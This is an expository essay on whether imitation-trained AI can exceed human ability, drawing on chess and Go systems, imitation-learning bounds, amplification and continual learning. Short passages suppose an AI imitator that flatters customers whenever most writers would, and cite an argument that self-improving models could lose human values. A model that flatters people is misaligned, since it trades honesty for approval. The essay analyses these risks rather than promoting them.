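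At a temperature near zero, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1450 and 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither passed its cap, as the proof predicts. A player rated 1450 should score about 93 points in 100 games against one rated 1000. ChessFormer 1000 therefore learned from some of the weakest players on Lichess but played at close to the site's average level. The average rating there was 1525 in 2020, and only 5% of players were below 1000, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*.

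Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move, and found that lowering the temperature raised it by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than five in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Their explanation is that a weak player often plays reasonably until making one terrible mistake. If different players make that mistake at different moments, most will play sensibly at any given moment, and the model copies the majority.

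ChessFormer 1500 didn't exceed the 1500 rating cap on its training games. Zhang and colleagues think that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 with random errors added, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the moves in the training games were most varied under the 1000 cap and least varied under the 1500 cap. This supports the explanation, but three caps give only three data points, and a small network that isn't given the board position might stall near 1500 whatever games it's trained on.

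The Maia chess models predict human moves from the position on the board. The original nine were each trained on 12 million games from one rating band between 1100 and 1900. They always play the move they predict is most probable, so they are a natural test of voting. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each model plays above the level of the players it learned from. They compare Maia 1100 to a committee of players rated 1100 who average out one another's idiosyncratic mistakes.

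Averaging over many players does not remove the mistakes that many of them share. When a human player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia, a chess model trained to imitate human players, predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time.

The Maia models are also much closer in strength than the players they learned from. The blog post *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance* reports performance ratings on 20,552 chess puzzles of 1411 for Maia 1100, 1434 for Maia 1500 and 1435 for Maia 1900. An 800-point gap between the groups of players thus shrank to 24 points between the models, although puzzle ratings aren't comparable with game ratings and so can't show how far each model is above or below its teachers. In games on Lichess, the ratings of the weakest and strongest Maia were less than 200 points apart. These two models also choose the same move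 in 65% of positions. Weak and strong players apparently agree on the most popular move more often than their results would suggest, and the weak ones choose other moves more often.

The same pattern appears at a higher level. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) tested a model called Allie, which also learned from human games. When Allie played its top choice of move, it was considerably stronger than people rated below 2100, but it lost 75% of its games against people rated above 2400.

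This suggests that voting helps most where people make many random errors, and helps little among the best players, whose remaining errors are often ones that nobody at their level sees. Zhang and colleagues say their result offers no evidence that a model could produce a solution beyond a human expert. The denoised model plays the moves its teachers would play if they were more consistent.

### Following whoever knows

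The proof also assumes that everybody contributes equally in every situation. But cardiologists write more about hearts than other people do, so a model that learns to predict text about hearts learns mostly from cardiologists, without anyone labelling them as experts.

For two experts, $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model sampling in proportion to its probabilities can achieve transcendence only if

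$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\,\big] > 0$$

Here $r_x(a)$ is the average reward that expert $a$ earns in situation $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of the training examples for that situation that came from $a$. In words, each expert has to contribute a larger share of the examples in situations where they are better.

Suppose a heart specialist and a skin specialist each answer 95% of questions correctly in their own field and 60% in the other's. On an exam split evenly between the fields, each scores 77.5%. If each wrote 90% of the text about their own field, the model scores

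$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.915$$

The model beats both doctors without any sharpening. If they wrote equally about both fields, the model scores 77.5%, the same as each doctor. If each wrote 90% of the text about the other's field, it scores 63.5%, which is worse than either. The expression in the theorem equals 0.28, 0 and −0.28 in these three cases. The model can beat both doctors only if this value is positive, but a positive value isn't enough. If one doctor were better in both fields, mixing in the other's answers could only lower the score.

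Abreu and colleagues tested this with their invented facts, which they divided into 5,000 topics. Each simulated expert was right about some topics much more often than about others. The chance that an expert wrote down a fact was $\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$, where $s$ is the expert's accuracy on that topic. At $\alpha = 1$, experts wrote nothing about topics they knew nothing about. At lower values of $\alpha$, they also wrote about topics outside their field.

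With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy improved steadily as $\alpha$ rose from 0.8 to 1. A small amount of ignorant commentary can matter a great deal because non-experts far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in 100 understands a topic and the other 99 know nothing about it. At $\alpha = 0.9$, for each fact, the expert writes one statement and the others together write about ten. If the 99 share a misconception, it appears about ten times as often as the truth.

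Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and partisan politics as examples of subjects on which the people who write the most know the least. A model that imitates the people who usually write about astrology will answer as they do. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of people born under Virgo, it listed them as if they were facts.

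The most familiar way chatbots exceed individual people is in breadth, probably because people specialise. No one is equally competent in cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, but the training text includes experts in each. A model that learns from all of them can easily beat the best individual on a broad enough test. It can also come close to everybody's pooled knowledge, but it can't pass it this way, because somebody in the data already knew each right answer it gives.

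### Answers that nobody had

Suppose one expert knows who wrote the screenplay of a film, and another knows which award that writer won. Neither expert alone can say which award the film's screenwriter won, but a model that learned both facts might be able to. Abreu and colleagues call this a two-hop question, because answering it requires finding one fact and then using it to find the second.

In this experiment, each simulated expert knew a single topic and made no errors. Abreu and colleagues trained the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on paragraphs of single facts. They also gave it 80,000 two-hop facts in which both steps lay within one expert's topic, so that it could learn the format and that facts can be chained. They tested it on about 65,000 two-hop questions whose two steps belonged to different experts.

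The model got 34% of these questions right. The best shortcut, guessing the most common answer of the right kind, gets 20%. Rewriting the single facts in more varied language raised the score to 37%. The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so most of its errors came from failing to combine them.

Abreu and colleagues explain why training might produce a combining rule at all by comparing two ways of storing the data. A model can memorise every two-hop answer separately, which takes one entry per answer. Or it can memorise the single facts and apply the same lookup twice, which takes one entry per fact plus a fixed cost for the chaining rule. If training favours the simplest method that fits the data, the second one wins once

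$$|D| \ge |F| + \kappa$$

where $|D|$ is the number of two-hop examples, $|F|$ is the number of single facts and $\kappa$ is the cost of the rule. With 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, the inequality would hold unless the rule cost more than about 25,500 entries. The model still failed on two questions in three. The argument gives a reason for the combining rule to appear, but real training doesn't reliably find the simplest solution.

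Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-hop examples, but the supply is limited because each example has to come from someone who knows both steps. As people specialize more narrowly, fewer of them can demonstrate how to connect two fields.

Writing out the intermediate step helped far more. When the model named the screenwriter first and then the award, it got over 60% right. Each step is then a question that some expert in the data could answer, so the model can again follow whoever knows, and the conclusion it reaches can still be new.

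Outside this artificial setting, the evidence is weaker. Cunningham notes that GPT-3 answered questions well in Catalan after training on only 35 million words of the language, so it can probably tell Catalan speakers things that none of them knows. But somebody writing in English presumably knew those things, and the model only had to translate them. He adds that models can write a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode, which may be beyond any living person. When he wrote the essay, he couldn't find a clear-cut question that a language model could answer and no human could.

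One of his hypothetical cases is closer to a discovery. Suppose the training text includes many astronomical observations containing a regularity that no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks the model where Venus will be on 16 June, a good imitator answers as a person would. But if it is asked to complete a record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", its best prediction may follow the regularity, which it would have learned from the observations.

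Cunningham calls a model super-strong if, on every question, it beats the person who answers that question best. He argues that a model can't become super-strong by averaging out noise or combining specialisms, but might by combining knowledge in new ways or having better prior assumptions than people do. If the pooled ceiling is what the right specialist would say to each question, an answer that joins two experts' facts passes it. Whether that answer, like an unproved theorem, also passes the ceiling set by the whole human record depends on whether the record includes everything that follows from it.

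Abreu and colleagues' framework doesn't cover skill discovery, their term for acquiring an ability that nobody in the data has. So their experiments can't show whether imitation could produce a new method of proof or a new kind of experiment. Many existing benchmarks couldn't show it either because, as Cunningham points out, they treat human answers as the correct ones and would mark a model's answer wrong even if it was better.

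### How far the model moves from its teachers

None of the three mechanisms uses a reward. The ChessFormers' game records ended with the result, but the training didn't favour the winner's moves over the loser's. Somebody has to decide to lower the temperature, on the assumption that common answers tend to be better, but that is a single judgement about the whole domain and doesn't require checking individual answers.

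As a result, the model's individual choices remain human ones. In a position where 60% of people play the most popular move, a model that always plays it is $\log(1/0.6) = 0.51$ nats away from them, but it still does what most of them do. Over a whole game, the difference is larger. Someone who plays the most popular move 60% of the time would play 40 of them in a row about once in 750 million games. The model does it every time, so it plays ordinary moves far more consistently than an ordinary person could.

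Voting should affect conduct the same way it affects chess moves. If one writer in 20 would lie in some situation, a model that matches that proportion lies one time in 20, and a model at a temperature near zero never does. If most writers would flatter a customer, the low-temperature model always does. So low-temperature sampling would remove the vices that only a few people have and entrench the ones that most people share. Abreu and colleagues likewise note that learning from many people can amplify their shared biases.

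The human anchor is weaker when a model combines knowledge that no one person had. A chemist who combined two published findings might realise that the result was dangerous and decide not to publish it. If no chemist ever combined them, the training text has no example of that decision for the model to imitate, only examples of how people have handled other dangerous knowledge.

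## Long tasks, many copies and open-ended discovery

Voting and pooled knowledge can make a model's single answers better than any individual's. Long tasks are harder for an imitator, because each action changes the situation it faces next. So a system that predicts each of its demonstrators' choices almost perfectly can still do much worse than they do over a whole task.

### How small mistakes grow

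*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes an example from a racing video game. A person drove some laps while a program recorded each screen image and the steering angle the person chose. A model then learned to predict the angle from the image. It predicted well, even on images it hadn't trained on. But when the model steered, the kart failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra training data fixed this.

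People mostly drive in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few images from near the edge. Sooner or later the model steers slightly wrong and the kart drifts towards the edge, where the screen looks like almost nothing in the training data. The model's next prediction is worse, and the kart drifts further out.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ decisions, each of which costs at most 1. In the situations that the expert encounters, the learner departs from the expert's choice with average probability $\varepsilon$. If $C$ is the expected total cost of a policy, $\hat\pi$ the learner and $\pi^*$ the expert, then

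$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The proof splits the task at the learner's first mistake. The probability of making any mistake during the task is at most $T\varepsilon$, the sum of the probabilities at each step. Until the first mistake, the learner is where the expert would be and incurs the same cost. After it, the remaining decisions add at most $T$ to the total cost. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $T\varepsilon \times T = T^2\varepsilon$.

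The table compares two learners that make one mistake per 1,000 decisions in familiar situations. One recovers from each mistake at once, and the other gets every decision wrong after its first mistake.

| Decisions in the task | Expected mistakes with instant recovery | Expected mistakes with no recovery | The bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
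| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Without recovery, a task of 100 decisions produces about 90 times as many mistakes as a task of ten.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a better bound, $uT\varepsilon$, for learners that are accurate in the situations they get themselves into. The term $u$ is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a driver can always get back to the middle of the road at a cost of 3, then $T = 1{,}000$ decisions with an error rate of $\varepsilon = 1/1{,}000$ add at most 3 to the expected total. The proof replaces the learner with the expert one decision at a time, starting from the end, and each replacement changes the cost by at most $u$ times the chance of a mistake at that step.

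Their method for making the learner accurate in those situations is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The model drives while a person, without taking control, records how they would have steered for each image the model encounters. The program adds these examples to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process. With the same number of examples from the teacher, the kart's failures soon fell to almost none.

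DAgger is still imitation, since it uses no reward and every training example is a person's choice. So compounding errors alone don't limit imitation to human level. But DAgger needs a person who knows what to do in whatever situation the learner reaches.

### When long tasks do no extra harm

The quadratic growth is a worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, worked out conditions under which plain imitation avoids it. The expert must always take the same action in the same situation. The model must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, and it must use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. Suppose that training picks one of $|\Pi|$ candidate policies by minimising the usual logarithmic loss on $n$ demonstrations. If $J$ is the average total reward over a whole task and $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible total, then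 with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8\,R_{\max}\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound depends on the length of the task only through $R_{\max}$. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the imitator loses at most 1.4% of the maximum reward, whether the task has ten steps or 10,000.

The proof again uses the first point where the expert and the imitator disagree. Until then, they are in the same situation, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same in the expert's runs as in the imitator's. A model that departs from the expert in few of the recorded runs will therefore do so in few of its own.

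This is consistent with the table, which assumes a fixed error rate per decision. A longer demonstration contains more examples, and under Foster and colleagues' conditions these lower the error rate enough to offset the extra length.

People don't meet the first condition, because they often act differently in the same situation. Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert is unpredictable and each step carries its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total loss below a fixed amount can grow with the square of the task's length. No learning algorithm can avoid this in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss did not grow with the task's length. But the expert in both was an AI trained by reinforcement learning, whose behavior a similar network can easily represent.

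The second condition may matter more in practice. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that plain imitation did well on easy simulated robots, but on harder ones, such as a humanoid and a dog, it got worse as the task got longer. It suggests that the more fundamental cause may be a mismatch between what the learner can represent and what the expert does. Imitators of people probably always have some mismatch, because a person's next action depends on memories and intentions that no recording contains.

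In the worst case, errors grow faster for robots that move continuously than for systems that pick from a list of moves. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), a policy that reacts only to the current state can multiply its errors by as much as $2^T$ over $T$ steps. Predicting $k$ actions at a time limits the growth to about $(k+1)^{T/k}$. Over 40 steps, predicting ten actions at a time reduces the worst-case factor from about a trillion to about 14,600. Predicting single actions from older observations gives the same benefit, so the robot doesn't need to predict several actions at once.

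Imitation often does better on real tasks than these bounds suggest. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that learning from human demonstrations has solved robot tasks that the reinforcement learning methods compared with it could not. It recommends checking the data and its coverage for causes of failure before blaming imitation itself.

### Tasks that nobody can demonstrate

If no person can perform a task, there are no successful examples to copy. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, studied three tasks that skilled operators failed nearly every time when controlling a two-armed robot through a virtual reality headset. The robot had to carry a plate of eight small tomatoes without spilling any, pass a marker from one hand to the other and stand it upright, or pour wine into a glass.

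But the operators could say what went wrong even when they couldn't avoid it. Song and colleagues' system, GLIDE, uses this difference. A coding agent reads a description of the task and writes a program called a "guardrail" that filters the operator's commands. For the plate, the guardrail limits the difference in height between the two arms. After the operator makes ten attempts, the agent studies the videos and revises the program. In one round of the marker task, the operator got the marker upright in nine of ten attempts but then knocked it over while letting go, so the agent added a slow release.

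After two revisions, Song and colleagues trained a robot policy to imitate the guarded attempts, including the failed ones. Each figure below comes from ten attempts.

| Task | Person alone | Person with an expert's hand-written guardrails | Person with GLIDE | Trained policy with guardrails | Trained policy without guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato plate | 0% | 20% | 70% | 70% | 0% |
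| Marker | 10% | 60% | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Wine | 0% | 60% | 90% | 60% | 40% |

With ten attempts each, a gap between 60% and 70% means little, but the rise from near zero is too large to be luck. The GLIDE column probably overstates performance a little, because it reports the best of three versions, chosen using those same attempts. Song and colleagues later collected 60 more wine attempts with the final guardrails to train the policy. Half of these failed, although the researchers may have chosen that balance deliberately.

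The trained policies never did better than the guarded operators, as one would expect from imitation. But they did far better than the unaided operators, so adding a program to the human demonstrator raised the ceiling. Human effort and imitation alone don't explain the increase, because the agent revised its program after seeing which attempts succeeded, which is a small amount of outcome optimisation.

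### Splitting questions among copies

An AI system that works at a human level is easy to copy and can run faster than a person. A thousand copies working at ten times human speed would do 10,000 person-years of work every year. They would produce more than one person could, but whether they could do work too hard for any person depends on whether that work can be split into parts that each copy can handle.

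The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI trained to imitate humans might surpass them. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he grants that mimicry seems unable to go beyond human level, but points out that demonstrators can use AI systems themselves. An assisted demonstrator could perform far better than people can alone, and a model could then imitate that performance. He calls this a big open question.

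His scheme for doing this repeatedly is called iterated amplification and distillation:

1. Developers train a model to imitate a person who answers questions in ten minutes.
2. The person receives a harder question and splits it into, say, five smaller ones. Copies of the model answer these, and the person combines the answers. This step is amplification.
3. Developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly from the original question. This step is distillation.
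4. The person receives a still harder question and copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats.

Each answer from the first model stands for ten minutes of human thought. After one round, an answer stands for an hour, because it combines five such answers with ten minutes of the person's own work. After five rounds it stands for about 650 hours, and after ten rounds for about 1,000 years of full-time work. Nobody scores the results. Every model predicts what a person would say if helped by the previous model, so the scheme is an attempt to exceed human ability without optimising for outcomes.

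The scheme assumes that people can split hard questions into easier ones, that a single model can learn what a whole tree of copies worked out, and that errors don't build up. Suppose a person or model makes a mistake on 1% of the pieces, and one wrong piece ruins the final answer. After two rounds, an answer combines 31 pieces and is right 73% of the time. After three rounds it combines 156 and is right 21% of the time, and after four it is almost always wrong. The scheme therefore needs a way to catch errors at each level, for example by having several copies answer the same question and vote.

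Voting can work very well if a task is split into small, simple pieces. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with 20 discs. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils it. Each call to a model chose a single move, and several calls voted on every move until one answer was far enough ahead. The system made no errors. But the instructions included a strategy for the puzzle, so the models only had to carry it out, whereas nobody has such a strategy for an unsolved scientific problem.

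Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the full cycle in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). It worked on small algorithmic problems such as finding shortest paths, but a simple program replaced the person who splits the questions. The method in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) resembles one round of this cycle. A model breaks a question into sub-questions, which serve as hints that make a correct solution more likely. Training then teaches a reasoning model to produce such solutions without the hints. But the training also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the model learns from checked answers as well as from imitation.

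The robot study is also roughly one round of amplification and distillation, and it shows that distillation can lose a lot of skill. On the tomato task, the person and the guardrail program together succeeded 70% of the time, but the policy that imitated them never succeeded without the program, because much of the skill was still in the program.

Steven Byrnes thinks some work can't be split at all. He imagines competent adults from a century before linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, who each work for one hour, leave notes and never return. He predicts that they would never invent the subject, however many took part. Matrices, determinants, eigenvectors and the rest make sense only in terms of one another, and learning them well enough to add anything takes much longer than an hour, so everyone would spend their hour trying to understand the notes. The research organisation Ought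 ran loosely related experiments around 2018 to 2020, in which programmers worked briefly on a problem and passed it on.

The example is a thought experiment, but it shows what amplification has to assume. Distillation is supposed to solve this problem because each new model starts out with what its predecessors worked out together, as if it had already read and understood the notes. Byrnes's main test is about whether distillation can do that for concepts nobody has had before.

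### The sealed box

In comments below *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes asks whether millions of language models, sealed in a box with a simulated world and left alone for thousands of years, would develop new sciences and technologies. Humans did so over a similar period, with roughly the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors and no textbooks to start from. Byrnes thinks today's language models could not.

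The models would have to store their discoveries somewhere, such as the context window, the text that a model can take into account at once. Byrnes thinks this would fail because, after a few centuries, entire fields would exist only in the context window, and language models poorly handle large amounts of interconnected material unlike anything in their training data.

The other option is to keep updating the models' weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The system then needs a rule for choosing which new ideas to train on. Byrnes argues that if it keeps whatever seems right to the models, it will sometimes keep mistakes. Training on a mistake makes the models more confident in it, and later ideas build on it. If 5% of the ideas that seem right are wrong, and each idea rests on the previous one, a chain of 14 ideas is more likely than not to contain an error. He expects that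 repeating this training for long enough would make the models dumber instead of smarter.

The models face the same problem as the kart, but DAgger can't solve it here. DAgger needed a driver who knew how to steer back from the edge of the road, and no one in the box has expertise in what the models are exploring. Byrnes concludes that something other than imitation must decide which ideas survive, and that it has to be grounded in results, such as whether a plan worked. The longer the box runs, the more of the models' knowledge would come from that process instead of human text. He thinks human values would fade along with the rest of what the models learned from that text.

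Some commenters object that imitation and the pursuit of results aren't the only ways to learn. People also learn from surprise, and a model can learn about the world by predicting what it observes. Byrnes agrees that prediction can correct beliefs, but says it doesn't show which actions to take in an unfamiliar field. Even research that consists only of thinking involves choosing what to think about next.

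The argument about selection seems partly right, because a system that judges its new ideas only by how plausible they seem has no protection against plausible errors. But a program that checks proofs can show whether a theorem holds without anyone pursuing a goal in the world, and an experiment can show whether a prediction came true. So the argument establishes that a sealed box needs some test of success, but not how broad that test has to be.

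### Imitating the process of discovery

A commenter on Byrnes's post objects that people invented writing and science, so a good enough imitator of people should be able to invent things too. The commenter argues that the box shows a weakness of today's models, not of imitation. If models could imitate the way people make discoveries, they would be guided by results as people are, and they might also pick up the social instincts that restrain people.

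Byrnes replies that a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but can't in general imitate the change from one to the other. If a model were trained on the diaries of 1,000 people who each spent a month learning category theory, he expects it would learn category theory and beginners' misconceptions about it, but not a general method for making sense of new subjects that would work on a field that doesn't exist yet.

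*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as the ability to keep improving throughout one's existence. Most language models lack this ability, so a model doesn't remember what was explained to it in an earlier conversation. In the March 2026 post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues that imitation can't supply it, because a trained imitator would have to reproduce with frozen weights what happens in a learner whose weights change over millions of steps.

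A commenter there answered that a model can write notes to itself, so a long chain of written reasoning can hold far more than a single pass through the network can. Reinforcement learning could also teach the model to write explanations that suit it. A commenter on the earlier post had made a similar suggestion about people who forget everything after an hour but take obsessive notes.

Byrnes thinks that notes don't help a language model enough. To choose each token, the model passes the text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones before it. Concepts also build on each other, as eigenvectors do on matrix multiplication, so the model would have to work through the whole chain of concepts within one pass. Notes only add to the text it has to process. A human student's brain, by contrast, changes as she studies, so after some weeks she can understand a textbook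 page that made no sense to her at first.

The commenter replied that well-chosen notes could carry conclusions from the last layers of one pass to the first layers of the next. Early layers could then store a useful summary of a new concept for later passes. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this but thought larger ones might manage it. The two agree about how the network works but disagree about how much understanding a few sentences can pass on.

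One experiment that could go a long way towards settling this is to train a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, give it linear algebra textbooks to read, and ask it hard questions whose answers aren't in the books. Byrnes strongly expects the model to fail, and nobody had tried the experiment when he wrote. To support his prediction, he said that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models hadn't produced useful new conceptual frameworks. Later in 2026, AI systems proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, which weakens that evidence, although a proof of an old conjecture need not involve a new framework. Those systems relied on far more than imitation and worked in fields with plenty of existing text, so their success doesn't settle the linear algebra question either way.

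Developers might also get around the limit by turning what a model learns during use into weight updates. In February 2026, researchers at Sakana AI presented a network that reads a document and immediately produces a small update to a separate language model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as continual learning in his sense. He says that if a program gathers a model's best ideas and trains on them in a loop, the learning comes from that program and not from imitation. His claim about imitation can then still hold, but it is narrower, because a model that learned its starting abilities by imitation could still keep improving if developers built such a loop and found a reliable way to choose what goes into it.

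Imitation may also have large effects without passing the test. The commenter who defended notes points out that AI research already has well-developed concepts, and that many improvements need few new ones. Models that can't invent a new science might therefore still automate much of that research. If they did, they could help find the learning method they lack, and the argument gives no reason to think that method would be imitation.

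## Games where search and self-play passed the human record

A system that learns from its own ideas needs a reliable way to tell good ones from bad ones. Board games provide one because the rules determine who won. Researchers can also use game ratings to measure how much each part of a system's training adds to its strength, and they can leave human games out of the training to see what changes.

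Search was enough to take computers past the best human at chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining enormous numbers of continuations and scoring them with a formula based on grandmasters' knowledge. Go was much harder to search because a position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind published a series of systems that combined learning with search or self-play. These systems still give the clearest measurements of what outcome optimisation adds to imitation.

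### A human-trained network inside a search

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe the first of these systems, AlphaGo. They first trained a network to imitate human play by predicting moves in 160,000 games between strong amateurs on an online Go server. On positions it hadn't seen, the network's top choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

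Without search, this network had an Elo rating of 1517, compared with 2908 for Fan Hui, the European champion. It learned from players ranked between sixth and ninth dan, but a comparison with other programs puts it at about third or fourth dan. So it played worse than the players it imitated, unlike the chess models that gained strength by averaging out the mistakes of theirs.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a copy of the network played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. After a day, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games, a gap of about 240 Elo points.

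Silver and colleagues also wanted a second network that could predict the winner from a position. Human games didn't provide enough data for this. Neighbouring positions in a game are almost identical and share the same result, so the network memorised the results, and its error was 0.37 on new positions against 0.19 on those it had trained on. They then had the reinforcement-trained network play 30 million games against itself and trained the second network on one position from each game. Its error on new positions fell to 0.234.

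AlphaGo uses these networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores thousands of possible continuations from the current position. At each step, the search favours moves that have led to good results so far, as well as moves it has seldom tried but to which the human-trained network gives a high probability. It scores the end of each continuation with the winner-predicting network and a fast simulation of the rest of the game. AlphaGo then plays the move that the search has tried most often.

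With search, AlphaGo's rating on a single machine was 2890, high enough that the imitation network playing alone should win only about one game in 2,700 against it. A version running on many machines beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. Another version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

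AlphaGo's search worked better with moves suggested by the human-trained network than with moves suggested by the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Reinforcement learning helped AlphaGo mainly by producing better training data for the network that predicts the winner.

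AlphaGo therefore looked first at moves people would consider, but the search could overrule those suggestions. Its 37th move in the second game against Lee surprised him and the commentators. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) calls the move a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had.

### Learning from one's own search

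In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random numbers in its network and knew only the rules. A single network took in a position $s$ and gave both a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeated a loop:

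1. In each position, a search guided by the current network runs 1,600 simulations.
2. The program chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one, and plays both sides until the game ends.
3. The rules determine the winner, recorded as $z = +1$ or $z = -1$ from the point of view of the player to move.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's choices and its estimate moves towards the actual result.
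5. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one, it takes over the search and the next games.

Within a search, each simulation follows the move with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of the simulations that went through that move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ sets how much weight the network's prediction gets.

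Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% to three moves, but their average results are 0.50, 0.56 and 0.20. If $c$ is 1 and these averages stay fixed, a search of 1,600 simulations tries the moves about 410, 1,185 and 5 times. The second move gets 74% of the tries, although the network gave it a probability of only 25%, because its average result is slightly better than the first move's.

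Training then lowers the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large. $\pi_a$ is the share of tries that the search gave to move $a$. The second part of the loss is an imitation loss, like the one for predicting human moves, except that the demonstrator is the same network with a search on top. A network that has learned to imitate its search suggests better moves to the next search, which then becomes a better demonstrator.

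Iterated amplification and distillation has the same structure. The important difference is that AlphaGo Zero also learns from $z$, the result of each game. If the network overrates a kind of position, the program will steer into such positions and lose, and the recorded losses will lower the estimate. Byrnes expects language models in a sealed box to lack this kind of correction. AlphaGo Zero was also in something like a sealed box, but it kept improving because it had the rules of Go, which determined who won each game.

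A loop like this could also get stuck on the moves it favored early in training. AlphaGo Zero therefore added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search sometimes examined moves the network rated poorly.

The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version 100–0.

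Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games and gave it the same kind of search. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network, getting 54.3% correct against 49.0%. But the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random moves. The self-taught network also predicted the winners of professional games with less error (0.177 against 0.207), although it had never trained on a human game.

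Silver and colleagues think this may mean that AlphaGo Zero learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play, but its move predictions suggest that the difference is limited. Without training on any human games, it still chose the professional's move about half the time, and a larger network trained for 40 days matched 51.3% of moves. Most of the agreement between the human-trained network and the professionals therefore seems to arise because the same moves are good whoever plays them.

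The program's training history supports the same conclusion. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. It later found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually favored some previously unknown variations. But it took a long time to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

The table gives ratings from the tournaments in the two Go papers, which use roughly the same scale.

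| Player | Learned from | Search during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation network, 2016 | Human games | No | 1517 |
| AlphaGo on one machine, 2016 | Human games, then self-play | Yes | 2890 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | Self-play | No | 3055 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | Yes | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play | Yes | 5185 |

AlphaGo Zero's final network was rated slightly above Fan Hui, who was rated 2908, even without search. Training had compressed a great deal of search into one quick evaluation, but adding search raised the rating by another 2,130 points.

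DeepMind (2017) attributed AlphaGo Zero's strength to a technique "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The results for AlphaGo Master complicate this explanation. Master used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, though this result doesn't isolate the effect of the human games because Master also used handcrafted descriptions of the board and fast simulated games. Master had already beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human play had not limited it to human level.

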